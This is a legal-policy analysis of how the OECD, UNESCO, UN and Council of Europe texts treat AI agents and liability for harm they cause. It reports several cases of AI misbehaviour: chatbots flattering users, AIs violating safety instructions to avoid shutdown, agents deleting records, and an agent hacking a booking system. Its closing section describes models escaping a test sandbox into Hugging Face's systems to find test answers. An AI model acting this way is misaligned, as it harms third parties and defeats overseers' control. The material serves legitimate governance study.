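The UN panel departed furthest from the OECD definition. It described AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and added "actions" to the usual outputs. The panel called AI a moving target, and wrote that modern systems all learn from experience in the form of data. Goals appear three pages earlier, in its definition of an agent, but the panel does not specify whose goals they are. Adding "actions" updates the list but does not necessarily widen it, because the OECD's list begins with "such as" and an action can already count as an output.

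### Objectives that nobody wrote down

An explicit objective is a goal that a developer states and codes directly into a system, such as minimising a cost. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an implicit objective is an unstated goal that can be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. It may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

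Flattery by chatbots is an example. Developers often train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well on that model. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, people pick the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. The second model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and the chatbot learns to agree with users across many conversations. The objective in the code is a high score. Nobody wrote "flatter the user", and the developer may even have told the people comparing answers to reward honesty.

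The United Nations panel wrote that chatbots developed this habit "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment", which credits software with a motive. Salvaggio counters that training strengthened the habit and that executives released the result because their business depends on keeping users engaged. On this view, the panel mistook engineered behaviour for behaviour that emerged by itself.

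Salvaggio is right about the cause, but "engineered" suggests that somebody wanted the result. An employer who pays call-centre staff by the number of calls may find them hanging up on difficult customers. The employer caused this without asking for it, and would be unwise to tell customers that it emerged by itself. A developer is in much the same position. An implicit objective can still be foreseeable, and becomes more so with every published case. The panel links flattering chatbots to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths, so a company that releases one now can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen such harm.

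A weakness of the Commission's test is that almost any regular behaviour can pass for the pursuit of a goal. The agent at PocketOS may have had an implicit objective of removing whatever blocked its task, or it may have made a mistake, and one deletion is not enough evidence to tell which. This does not affect whether the agent is an AI system, because it plainly had other objectives. But if a drafter copied "implicit objectives" into a clause on liability, the parties would have to argue about which implicit objectives the software had.

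The AI Act separates a system's objectives from the aims people have for it. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with particular tasks. When the system's behaviour departs from the intended purpose, a claimant can point to what the provider put in writing.

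### What the definition does and what the accountability principle does

The OECD's memorandum uses the definition only to establish what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation. The OECD's principles apply only to software that meets the definition, which does not set out who must do what.

The most relevant principle is 1.5, on accountability, under which AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. The OECD defines AI actors as those who play an active role in a system's life cycle, including people and organisations that deploy or operate it. The word "active" makes this definition narrower than UNESCO's, which extends to financing.

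Still, it is not always clear who counts as an AI actor. The OECD lists building a model as a life-cycle phase, so Anthropic should be an AI actor in the PocketOS case. But paragraph (c) of principle 1.5 mentions "suppliers of AI knowledge" alongside AI actors, as if they were different parties, and the OECD's definition of AI knowledge includes models. The paragraph also lists "AI system users" separately, although PocketOS could be said to have operated the agent. A company could cite this wording to argue that it is not an AI actor.

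The phrase "proper functioning" is also hard to apply to agents. If it means doing what a system's makers and users intended, the deletion at PocketOS was a malfunction, and the AI actors should account for it. A defendant could reply that the software worked as built, because the model produced a command and the surrounding program ran it. The first reading fits a principle about accountability better, but the OECD has not written it into the text.

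The reference to the state of the art can also make the principle less demanding. If nobody yet knows how to prevent an AI system from learning a certain kind of goal, its developer can argue that it met the standard of its day. That is a reasonable defence against blame but a less reasonable answer to the person who suffered the loss. The OECD principle does not separate the two, because it concerns accountability and gives nobody a right to compensation.

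Two parts of principle 1.5 suit agents fairly well. The first is that AI actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse a system's outputs and get answers to their inquiries. For an agent, this would sensibly include logging each command, the permission that allowed it and who granted that permission. The second is that AI actors should manage risks throughout the life cycle according to their roles, the context and "their ability to act". The quoted phrase draws attention to whoever could have prevented the harm, such as a company that could have withheld write access to a database, but it applies only to managing risk and not to the general sentence on accountability.

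### Overriding and shutting down

The OECD revised the Recommendation again on 3 May 2024 but did not change the definition of an AI system. The most important addition for agents is in principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. Under that principle, there should be mechanisms, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely take out of service AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour".

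The phrase "undesired behaviour" is useful because it covers conduct that nobody asked for. Elsewhere in the 2024 revision, the OECD concentrated on what people do with AI. Principle 1.2 now mentions risks from uses outside the intended purpose and from intentional or unintentional misuse. PocketOS was using a coding agent for routine coding, which fits neither category, but the deletion was still undesired behaviour.

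The new paragraph does not identify who should provide the mechanisms. The OECD explains in its notes that the aim is to allow systems to be overridden "by human interaction", but the principle omits those words. The omission may be helpful, because the principle as written also allows software that blocks every deletion until someone approves it, and a person cannot reliably step in within nine seconds.

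An override also has to work on a system that resists it. According to the United Nations panel, AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. A drafter who borrows the OECD paragraph should therefore name the party that maintains the override and place the control outside the agent's permissions, because an agent that can edit its own stop rule can disable it.

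### Does the drift remove the makers?

Salvaggio calls the underlying mistake "the system from nowhere", meaning writing that treats an AI product as an independent operator, cut off from the people who build and deploy it. The 2019 definition referred to the people who set a system's objectives and, by implication, to those who designed it, but by 2026 both references had gone. Salvaggio worries that countries without their own AI research will rely on the UN panel's report and repeat its omission in their policies.

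This is unconvincing as a criticism of the OECD. The 2019 phrase "human-defined" did not specify which human. A coding agent's objectives come partly from the company that trained the model, partly from the company that wrote its standing instructions and partly from whoever typed in the task, and the phrase gave no way to choose between them. The OECD assigned duties to AI actors then and still does. In 2024, after removing "human-defined", it expanded its text on traceability and risk management and moved that text into the accountability principle, which made the makers' duties more detailed.

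The old phrase could have helped makers. Suppose a statute applied only to systems with human-defined objectives, and a company's product caused harm while pursuing a goal it had learned in training. The company could argue that the law did not cover the product in that respect. It might well lose, since the product would also have objectives that people did define, but the 2023 wording rules the argument out. A broad scope clause brings more systems, and therefore more makers, under the law's duties.

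The criticism applies more strongly to the UN report because it has no accountability clause to make up for what the definition omits. The World Council of Churches' commentary on the report complained that the panel calls accountability a key pillar of access to justice but identifies no mechanisms for it. A legislator who copied only the panel's description of AI would have a scope clause with no duties attached.

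The report acknowledges the makers' role more than Salvaggio suggests. Salvaggio quotes one finding that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and treats it as an exception, but there are others. Under the heading "AI persuasion is engineered, not inevitable", the United Nations panel reported that post-training, the stage at which a developer refines a model's behaviour, can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that prompting can add a further 27%. It also observed that private firms make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally. The panel names companies in some passages but writes as though chatbots had plans of their own in others.

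Salvaggio's comparison with climate science points to a better remedy than a new definition. The UN's climate panel repeatedly states in its findings that human activity causes global warming. The AI panel could likewise state, each time it describes a harm, which decisions by which kinds of company contributed to it. Salvaggio cites no court or legislature that has excused a company because a definition left people out. The more plausible danger is that officials who read about systems that learn, act and deceive will focus on the systems and forget to ask who released them.

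### What the OECD says about agents

In the working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published on 13 February 2026, the OECD collected existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI and mapped their features onto the elements of its definition of an AI system. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes the analysis as "grounded in" that definition. The OECD thus treats agents as a kind of AI system that its Recommendation already covers.

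The trade publication PPC Land reported that all 18 sources in the OECD's mapping mentioned both objectives and outputs, and that the outputs were typically actions. Only four mentioned data or input. The two current international definitions each leave out one of the common elements. The OECD's includes objectives but does not list actions, while the UN panel's lists actions but not objectives. Neither omission excludes agents, but each leaves the description of an agent incomplete.

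The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, and even a thermostat has some. Agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over a long period and adapting a strategy. The phrase "levels of autonomy" in the definition does not capture agency by itself, because a system that runs unattended but never departs from its instructions may be highly autonomous with very little agency. The definition covers a system that invents a new goal halfway through a task because it includes the words "implicit objectives".

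The paper's scale of how freely a system can act is more useful for allocating responsibility. At the first level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. Claude Code is at the second level by default, and a user who switches on automatic approval but keeps watching moves it to the third. In both cases a person chose the setting, and an investigator can usually find out who. A clause that assigned duties "according to role" could refer to that choice, which would give "role" a more specific meaning than it has now.

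The OECD has not taken that step. The working paper is descriptive, and PPC Land reports that it leaves accountability in complex systems for further study. The OECD suggests that its next task be to sort systems into types by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. Osmond and Jego's criticism of existing definitions, including the OECD's, is a reason to add an agent's permissions to that list. According to PPC Land, the working paper mentions levels of access to tools as one possible basis.

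### How a change at the OECD spreads

The OECD can change its definition quickly. Its Digital Policy Committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it 23 days later. National parliaments did not have to ratify it. The 2024 revision was slower because it followed a five-year review. The committee must next report on whether the Recommendation is still relevant by May 2029, five years after that revision, and at least every ten years after that. It can act sooner, as it did in 2023, before the five-year review was finished.

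The effect of a new OECD definition on other texts depends on how each one borrowed it. The EU copied the words into the AI Act. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported in 2023 that the OECD expected its revision to go into the Act, so the OECD knew it was in effect helping to draft a binding law. New OECD wording would not change the Act's definition of "AI system", which EU legislators have left as it was while adding other definitions to Article 3. The Council of Europe's convention also has its own copy, which its parties would have to amend themselves.

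Other bodies refer to the OECD definition instead of copying it. The Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a guide for public agencies, adopts the definition and says agencies may consult the OECD's explanatory material. This keeps the guidance current with little effort. In a statute, the same approach would raise a constitutional question, because a decision by the OECD's members could change what the law covers without a vote in the national parliament. If the country were outside the OECD, its government would not have had a vote either. A drafter can avoid this by referring to the definition as it stood on a particular date, but the reference would then have to be updated.

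Regulators can adopt the OECD's explanatory material more easily than its definition. The European Commission's guidelines already rely on the OECD's 2024 memorandum to distinguish the phase in which people build a system from the phase in which they use it. If a new memorandum stated that outputs include actions, and that implicit objectives include goals an agent forms during a task, regulators in Brussels and Canberra could adopt both points without any change to a statute.

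## The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 States, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention is also known by its treaty series number, CETS 225. Eleven non-member States, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped to negotiate it. Unlike the UNESCO and OECD recommendations, it can bind States, but as of October 2026 it had not entered into force.

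The Council of Europe (2024) published an Explanatory Report with the treaty. It comments on each article and is often more useful on AI agents than the articles themselves. The Council warns at the start that the report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a lawyer can cite it as evidence of what the negotiators meant but not as a binding rule.

### A broad definition and a narrower scope

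Article 2 repeats the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system almost word for word, so the first two of the five questions have the same answers as before. An agent is an AI system, and its objectives need not come from a person. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, Parties (the States and organisations that the treaty binds) may make the definition more specific in national law without narrowing it. A government could therefore add "actions" to the list of outputs in its own statute without seeking approval.

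The treaty applies to far fewer cases than the definition suggests. Article 3 limits it to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. PocketOS's loss of its database was mainly commercial, so the treaty would be relevant only if, for example, losing customers' personal records affected their right to data protection. The treaty would apply much more clearly to a public office whose agent wrongly stops people's benefits.

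Article 3 also treats public and private bodies differently. Each Party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so a ministry cannot avoid the treaty by hiring a company to run the agent. For all other private actors, a Party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the substantive duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The Explanatory Report allows these measures to be administrative or even voluntary. All four companies in the PocketOS case would come under this weaker rule.

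The treaty does not cover national defence. A Party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. If police and intelligence services use the same AI agent, the treaty still covers police work with it unless national security is at stake.

The exception for research may matter more to the companies that build agents. It covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights. The article does not specify to whom the system must be available. A developer whose staff use an unreleased agent for everyday work could argue that the agent is still in research, though it is more naturally described as already in use. Testing an agent with open access to the internet could affect outsiders, which might be enough to bring the test within the treaty.

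### Who carries out an "activity"

The convention regulates "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, a phrase that recurs in most of its substantive articles. UNESCO and the OECD assign responsibilities to "AI actors", but the convention does not use that category. Most of its duties begin with "Each Party shall". They fall on States and apply to people and companies only through the laws and other measures that States adopt, so an injured person could not normally sue a company for breaching Article 9.

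The drafters chose not to define the activities in the treaty. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists eight examples, drawn from the OECD's work: planning and design, data collection and processing, development, testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement.

Suppose a benefits office asks an AI agent to tidy its records. The agent decides that 400 claims are duplicates and suspends the payments, which nobody asked it to do. The office's use of the agent is plainly an activity within the lifecycle of an AI system. It is less clear whether the suspension is also such an activity, and there are good textual arguments on both sides.

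An agent's commands can be read as lifecycle activities because "operation" is on the list and an agent operates by issuing commands. The drafters wanted to cover "any and all activities" from design to retirement, "no matter which actor is involved in them". They added that the word "within" should not limit the concept of the lifecycle and that they wanted the treaty to cover future risks. Agents also now do some of the listed work themselves, such as testing other models, and it would be odd if testing stopped being an activity because no person ran each test.

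However, Article 3 refers to activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors". The equally authentic French text uses *activités menées*, which means activities that someone carries out. An AI agent is not a public authority or, in ordinary legal language, a private actor. The negotiators also used different wording for a system's effects. In Article 15 a system "significantly impacts upon" human rights, and in Article 16 systems pose risks and have adverse impacts. This suggests that they distinguished between what people do with a system and what the system then causes.

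The second reading fits the words better. The activity is the office's operation of the agent, and the suspension is a result of it. The choice of reading makes little difference under Articles 9 and 14, which cover adverse impacts and violations "resulting from" activities. It could matter under Article 4, which requires States to ensure that the activities are consistent with obligations to protect human rights. If each of the agent's acts is an activity, the suspension itself has to meet that standard, but if only the operation counts, the office can argue that it ran the agent properly and that the suspension was an accident.

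### Accountability without a liability rule

Article 9 requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures that ensure "accountability and responsibility" when activities within the lifecycle harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not specify who must answer for the harm. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that those responsible for the activities should be answerable for their impacts, which is nearly circular. More helpfully, it calls for "clear lines of responsibility", so that people can trace each action or decision to a specific person or organisation. In the benefits case, the decision to suspend payments can be traced only to the model, so an investigator would also need a record of who gave the agent permission to change payments.

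Article 9 does not mention intention or foresight, so read literally, it applies to harm that nobody chose to cause. But the convention has no liability rule of its own, so it does not settle who must compensate the victim, whether the victim must prove fault or how several companies should share the cost. Each State chooses its own liability model. The drafters wrote that a State's measures "may include" civil and criminal liability, procedures for contesting decisions, or specific obligations on operators.

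The words "adopt or maintain" also allow a State to keep its present law if that law already meets the convention's requirements. Suppose the law lets victims recover damages only if they prove that someone should have foreseen the agent's act. The State could report that it has a liability regime, even though victims of unforeseeable acts would recover nothing. Another Party could reasonably object that Article 9 requires States to "ensure" accountability, and that this regime leaves nobody accountable for such acts. However, compensation is not the only form of accountability, so the State might still comply by requiring the operator to investigate and explain the act.

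Article 14, on remedies, is narrower. It covers "violations of human rights" instead of all adverse impacts, and only to the extent that a State's other international obligations require a remedy. Because human rights treaties mainly bind States, harm to a customer by a company's AI agent may not be a violation unless the State failed to protect the customer. The article is therefore more useful against the benefits office than against a software company.

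Its second paragraph requires states to ensure that information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and, where appropriate, available to the people affected. The information must be enough for them to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by the use of the system". Those people must also have an effective way to complain to the authorities. The word "decision" fits a refused loan, but an agent may issue hundreds of commands, none of which looks like a decision about a particular person. To contest a suspended payment, a claimant might need the record of the agent's whole run.

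The drafters left it to States to decide when an effect is "significant" and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. The Explanatory Report's paragraph on complaints mistakenly cites Article 25 for the oversight mechanisms, which are in Article 26. Article 25 covers international co-operation.

### Oversight, safeguards and risk

Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, but does not mention human oversight. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines oversight very broadly, to include everything from regulators and audits to ethical guidelines and awareness programmes, and only encourages States to provide for human oversight. A State could probably comply with Article 8 without requiring anyone to monitor an AI agent as it acts. The drafters also accepted that even a system's designers often cannot trace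 exactly how it reached an outcome, which makes transparency a matter of degree.

Article 15 is stronger. Where an AI system significantly affects people's enjoyment of human rights, States must ensure that those people have effective procedural guarantees under the applicable law. For systems that themselves take decisions, paragraph 103 of the commentary suggests that a person should review the decisions beforehand or afterwards. Where appropriate, the system should also have operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and the people who oversee it should have the competence, training and authority to do so. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act has almost the same wording.

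This passage suits agents better than any other in the treaty or its commentary. It goes further than the OECD's principle on overriding AI systems, because it requires the limit to hold even if the agent tries to get round it. In the benefits office, the payment software could block every suspension until an official approved it, and the agent could not change that rule. But the passage is commentary, and it is qualified by "where appropriate". A State that ignored it would breach the treaty only if the guarantees in Article 15 could not be "effective" without such constraints.

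Article 15 also requires States to seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This duty could cover an agent that negotiates with a landlord by email for a tenant, although it again applies only "as appropriate for the context".

Under Article 16, States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must take account of a system's "intended use", which is a poor guide to what an agent may do on its own. But they must also apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle and include monitoring, so States cannot assess only what the maker intended. Where appropriate, they must require tests before first use and whenever someone significantly modifies a system.

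Drafters of national law will have to decide whether new permissions count as a significant modification. If the benefits office lets an existing agent change payments as well as read them, the model is the same but the risk is much greater. The commentary supports treating this as a modification, since it describes the lifecycle as starting again after substantial changes in a system or its intended use. It also says assessors should consider changing real-world conditions. Article 16 lists severity and probability, and the commentary adds reversibility, which would justify stricter treatment of an agent that can delete records.

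Article 16 also requires each State to assess whether a ban, a moratorium or other measures are needed for uses of AI that the State itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Who has signed and ratified

In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 20 States and the European Union as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the convention. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

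Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by member States of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member State. On the October record, the convention needed four more ratifications. Fifteen of the 20 signatory States were members of the Council of Europe, and none belonged to the EU.

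The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the fifth ratification. If that came in December 2026, the earliest date would be 1 April 2027. Switzerland, a signatory, is still preparing its legislation. Consultation on a draft act should begin in spring 2027, according to Swiss OFCOM's government page *Artificial intelligence*. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, but the page does not list liability.

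Some websites wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. Werner (2024) stated in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that enough countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 1 November 2025, and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among them. The Treaty Database shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and does not list France as a separate signatory. Anyone who intends to rely on the convention can check the chart of signatures and ratifications at the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, because the treaty's status may have changed since October.

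### The EU's declaration on private companies

When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors by implementing the AI Act. The declaration, which the Treaty Database reproduces, covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Under the declaration, other EU law may also apply.

The EU thus chose the stronger of the two options in Article 3, but in practice a company's duties will come from the AI Act. The Act applies many of its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk, often because of the field they are used in, such as recruitment or credit. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a general coding agent usually would not, even if it had permission to delete a company's records. The developer of the underlying model may have separate duties, but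 these do not depend on what each customer allows the agent to do.

The declaration is weakest on Article 9. The AI Act leaves compensation mostly to other law, so an injured person would have to rely on product liability or national negligence rules. The declaration mentions such law only as something that may apply. The EU can also change what the convention means for companies in its territory by amending the AI Act alone.

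Other signatories have made different choices. Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without tying this to a particular statute. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The October record contained no declarations from the remaining signatories, which can still make one when they ratify. A company that sells the same agent in several countries could therefore face different duties under the same treaty. Parties may amend their declarations at any time, and the drafters expected those that took the weaker option to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolved.

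### Interpreting and amending the treaty

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will meet. Under Article 23, it can discuss technological developments, recommend how to interpret the convention and consider amendments. It could, for example, recommend that "activities" include the acts an agent chooses while someone is operating it, or that new permissions count as a significant modification. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, such recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. An interpretation agreed by all the Parties would carry more weight, because the general law of treaties requires a court to consider later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning.

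The treaty and its commentary differ on whether the Conference can meet without a request. Under Article 23, the Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers (the Council of Europe's main decision-making body) or a majority of the Parties asks. According to the commentary, the Conference can meet only at the request of one of those two. The treaty text prevails, so the Secretary General could call a meeting about AI agents without a request.

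Each Party must report to the Conference within two years on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private actors. If two Parties disagree about what an article means, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention does not create a court or give individuals a way to complain to an international body. The European Court of Human Rights is part of the Council of Europe, but it decides cases under a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

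Amending the convention is much harder than interpreting it. Any Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference can propose a change. The Committee must approve it after considering the Conference's opinion. Every Party must then accept it, so a single Party can block it. The change takes effect 30 days after the last acceptance. The drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor technical and procedural changes, and suggested separate protocols for major ones.

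The preamble also provides for "further instruments" on specific issues. An additional protocol on agents could include the liability rule that the convention lacks. States that wanted the protocol could adopt it without the agreement of every other Party, and it would bind only those that ratified it. A single State could act more quickly under Article 22, which allows any Party to give people more protection than the convention requires.

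## Tracing one harm done by an AI agent through the texts

One way to judge a text is to take a single harm and work out what the injured party would get under it. Five steps are enough, whether the text is a draft or already in force.

1. *Fix the facts.* Write down what the agent did, who gave it which task and permissions, where the loss occurred, and what each party knew at each point. Neutral verbs are safer at this stage. "The agent sent a command" leaves open a question that "the agent decided" and "the company hacked" have both already answered.

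2. *List the parties and what each controlled.* The list should include the victim and the States where the companies are based, as well as the developer, deployer and user. Control may mean setting the goal, training the model, choosing the permissions, watching the run or being able to stop it.

3. *Find what the text requires of each party.* "Shall", "should" and "are encouraged to" create very different expectations. If the text gives a party no duty, write "nothing", because a guess at what the drafters would have wanted hides the gap.

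4. *Check whether it binds.* A treaty has to be in force, the relevant State has to have joined it, and the case has to fall within its scope.

5. *Ask what the victim can claim.* The answer should cover whom the victim can claim from, in which court and on what proof, and whether success would bring money or only an explanation.

### A purchasing agent and four States

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer in State A tells an AI purchasing agent to cut its supply costs by 10%. A deployer in State B built the agent on a model from a developer in State C. While looking for savings, the agent enters a supplier's computer system in State D without permission, and the supplier loses 2 million euros. No one ordered the intrusion, and the three companies did not foresee it.

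Something like this has allegedly happened on a small scale. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class.

In the invented case, nobody controlled the whole run. The manufacturer, as the user, chose the 10% target and the accounts the agent could work with. The deployer wrote the agent's standing instructions, set its default permissions and kept the logs. The developer trained the model and holds the results of any tests it ran on the model's behaviour. The supplier was in charge of its own security, and a defendant will certainly raise that point.

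A negligence claim usually depends on what a careful company should have foreseen, not on whether anyone actually foresaw the harm. The UN scientific panel wrote in its July 2026 report that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported. A company that deployed an agent after the report was published had a public warning of the general danger, though not of this particular intrusion. National courts would have to decide whether a general warning is enough.

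### The four texts applied to the case

| Text | Duties of the three companies | Duties of the four States | Legal force | Supplier's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Bear responsibility and liability according to role | Ensure investigation and redress; clarify liability law where necessary | Not binding | None directly; supports an argument that someone must be liable |
| General Assembly resolutions | Stop using systems that pose undue risks to human rights | Promote accountability and human oversight | Not binding | None |
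| OECD recommendation | Be accountable, keep traceable records, manage risks | Promote and implement the principles | Political commitment by States that joined | None; supports a request for records |
| Council of Europe convention | None directly | Ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Binding on its Parties once in force | None directly; possibly a remedy in national law |

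All three companies are AI actors under the UNESCO recommendation, because the term includes end-users. Each should be liable according to its role, so the supplier would first have to argue about what each company's role was. UNESCO's rule that a person should make irreversible decisions probably doesn't help, because the deployer can end an intrusion in seconds, even if the resulting loss is permanent, and nobody understood beforehand that the agent might attempt one.

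The General Assembly's call to stop using risky systems can extend to companies, but it concerns risks to human rights, so it is probably not aimed at software that looks for cheaper supplies. The Assembly's passage on human oversight concerns decisions that affect end-users, and the supplier never used the agent.

The OECD recommendation gives companies the most practical guidance. The deployer is an AI actor, the developer very probably is, and so is the user if it operated the agent. The OECD says AI actors should keep records that let others trace what the agent did. It also calls for a way to override a system that behaves in an undesired way, but that would have helped here only if somebody had noticed the intrusion in time. A block on logging in to outside systems would have worked better, and the deployer was best placed to build one.

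The Council of Europe's convention places its duties on States, so the three companies have none under it.

Under UNESCO's paragraph 55, States should ensure that someone investigates the harm and that the supplier gets redress, but the paragraph does not specify which of the four States should act. State D has the victim but none of the companies, while States A, B and C each have a company that may have followed local law, so each government could reasonably wait for another. The General Assembly and OECD texts do not settle this either, since a promise to promote accountability does not commit a government to deal with a particular claim.

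Article 9 of the convention is firmer, but a purely commercial loss, like PocketOS's, is probably outside the treaty's scope. A supplier in Europe could reply that Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as people, which might bring the case within the treaty's scope. Even then, the supplier would be arguing about what a State failed to do, not making a claim against the three companies.

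Only the convention can bind States, and in October 2026 it was not yet in force. Even once it is, it will help the supplier only if the right States have joined. The deployer is in State B, and if State B is not a Party, it owes State D nothing under the convention, even if State D is a Party.

General international law offers the supplier slightly more. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, companies' human rights commitments are voluntary, but States arguably have a duty to take care when they let companies develop and deploy agents on their territory, and this duty extends to harm done to private companies abroad. State D could therefore complain to State B or State C, but its government would decide whether to do so, and the supplier could only ask it to.

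**The supplier's claim.** None of the four texts gives the supplier a right to compensation. Its lawyers could quote UNESCO's phrase "always ultimately" against a defendant who argues that no human is responsible. They could cite the OECD's traceability principle when asking for the agent's logs, but a company that refused would not breach any international obligation. The convention's article on remedies covers only human rights violations, so it is unlikely to help with a commercial loss.

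### What the supplier would have to do instead

The supplier would have to sue in a national court, and the four texts do not determine which one or whose law applies. Courts in many countries apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, which is probably State D. A judgment from State D is useful only if the defendant has assets there or in a country whose courts will enforce the judgment.

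The claimant then needs evidence. The European think tank interface describes a "many hands" problem, in which so many companies help to develop, integrate and deploy an agent that it is hard to tell who is accountable. It also notes that a claimant will struggle to show that anyone could have prevented the harm, because agents are unpredictable. Proof is probably hardest against the developer, which is furthest from the event and holds evidence that nobody else has seen. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds that the gaps in liability are widest for model developers.

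Even if all three companies are at fault, the amount the supplier recovers can depend on the rule for dividing the loss. For agents from several developers that work together, Srinivasan (2026) lists three options for legislators: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible. Suppose a court puts 50% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the user and 20% on the developer, and the deployer is insolvent. Under proportional liability, the supplier recovers 600,000 euros from the user and 400,000 from the developer, and loses the other million. Under joint and several liability, it can recover the full 2 million from either of them, and that company then bears the deployer's unpaid share. UNESCO's phrase "corresponding to their role" seems closer to proportional liability but is compatible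 with both rules.

Changing one fact of the case at a time can expose gaps in a draft. If a change that ought to matter makes no difference to the result, the drafter has probably left something out. If the developer's own tests had shown the model entering systems without permission, the negligence claim would be much stronger, but the result under UNESCO's paragraph 42 would be the same because the paragraph does not mention foresight. If instead the user had switched off a setting that required approval for each new login, responsibility would shift towards the user under almost any view of "role", and the supplier could show that the user had switched it off with one line from a log.

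### The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of test problems to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks because it wanted to measure the most they could do. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models under evaluation had left their isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

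The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI later examined the evidence, which included disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. Its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dates the agents' activity from May to July and finds that no human directed the individual steps. A UN News account, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents passed over 70,000 messages and files to one another. Those figures measure how much the agents coordinated and don't show how many entered Hugging Face's systems.

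The parties are easy to identify. OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment, set the permissions and assigned the task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Hugging Face was the main victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also accessed the environment of a Modal Labs customer and an account on another service. A previously unknown flaw in an outside vendor's software helped the agents reach the internet. That vendor played a much smaller role than OpenAI, but even this case involved more than one company's work.

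Establishing the facts was harder than identifying the parties. Early news reports said the agents left the test environment in mid-July. The panel's longer timeline matters because, according to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Official accounts also differ on whether OpenAI released the prototype. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI described it as internal only.

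That difference would matter under the Council of Europe convention's exception for research. OpenAI could rely on the exception for the prototype, but a regulator could answer that a test of cyberattack skills could obviously affect outsiders' rights if the agents got out. Nobody needed to settle the point, because the treaty was not in force and the United States had not ratified it. UNESCO's paragraph 42 is easier to apply here than in the purchasing case because OpenAI held every role, but Hugging Face could not have enforced it.

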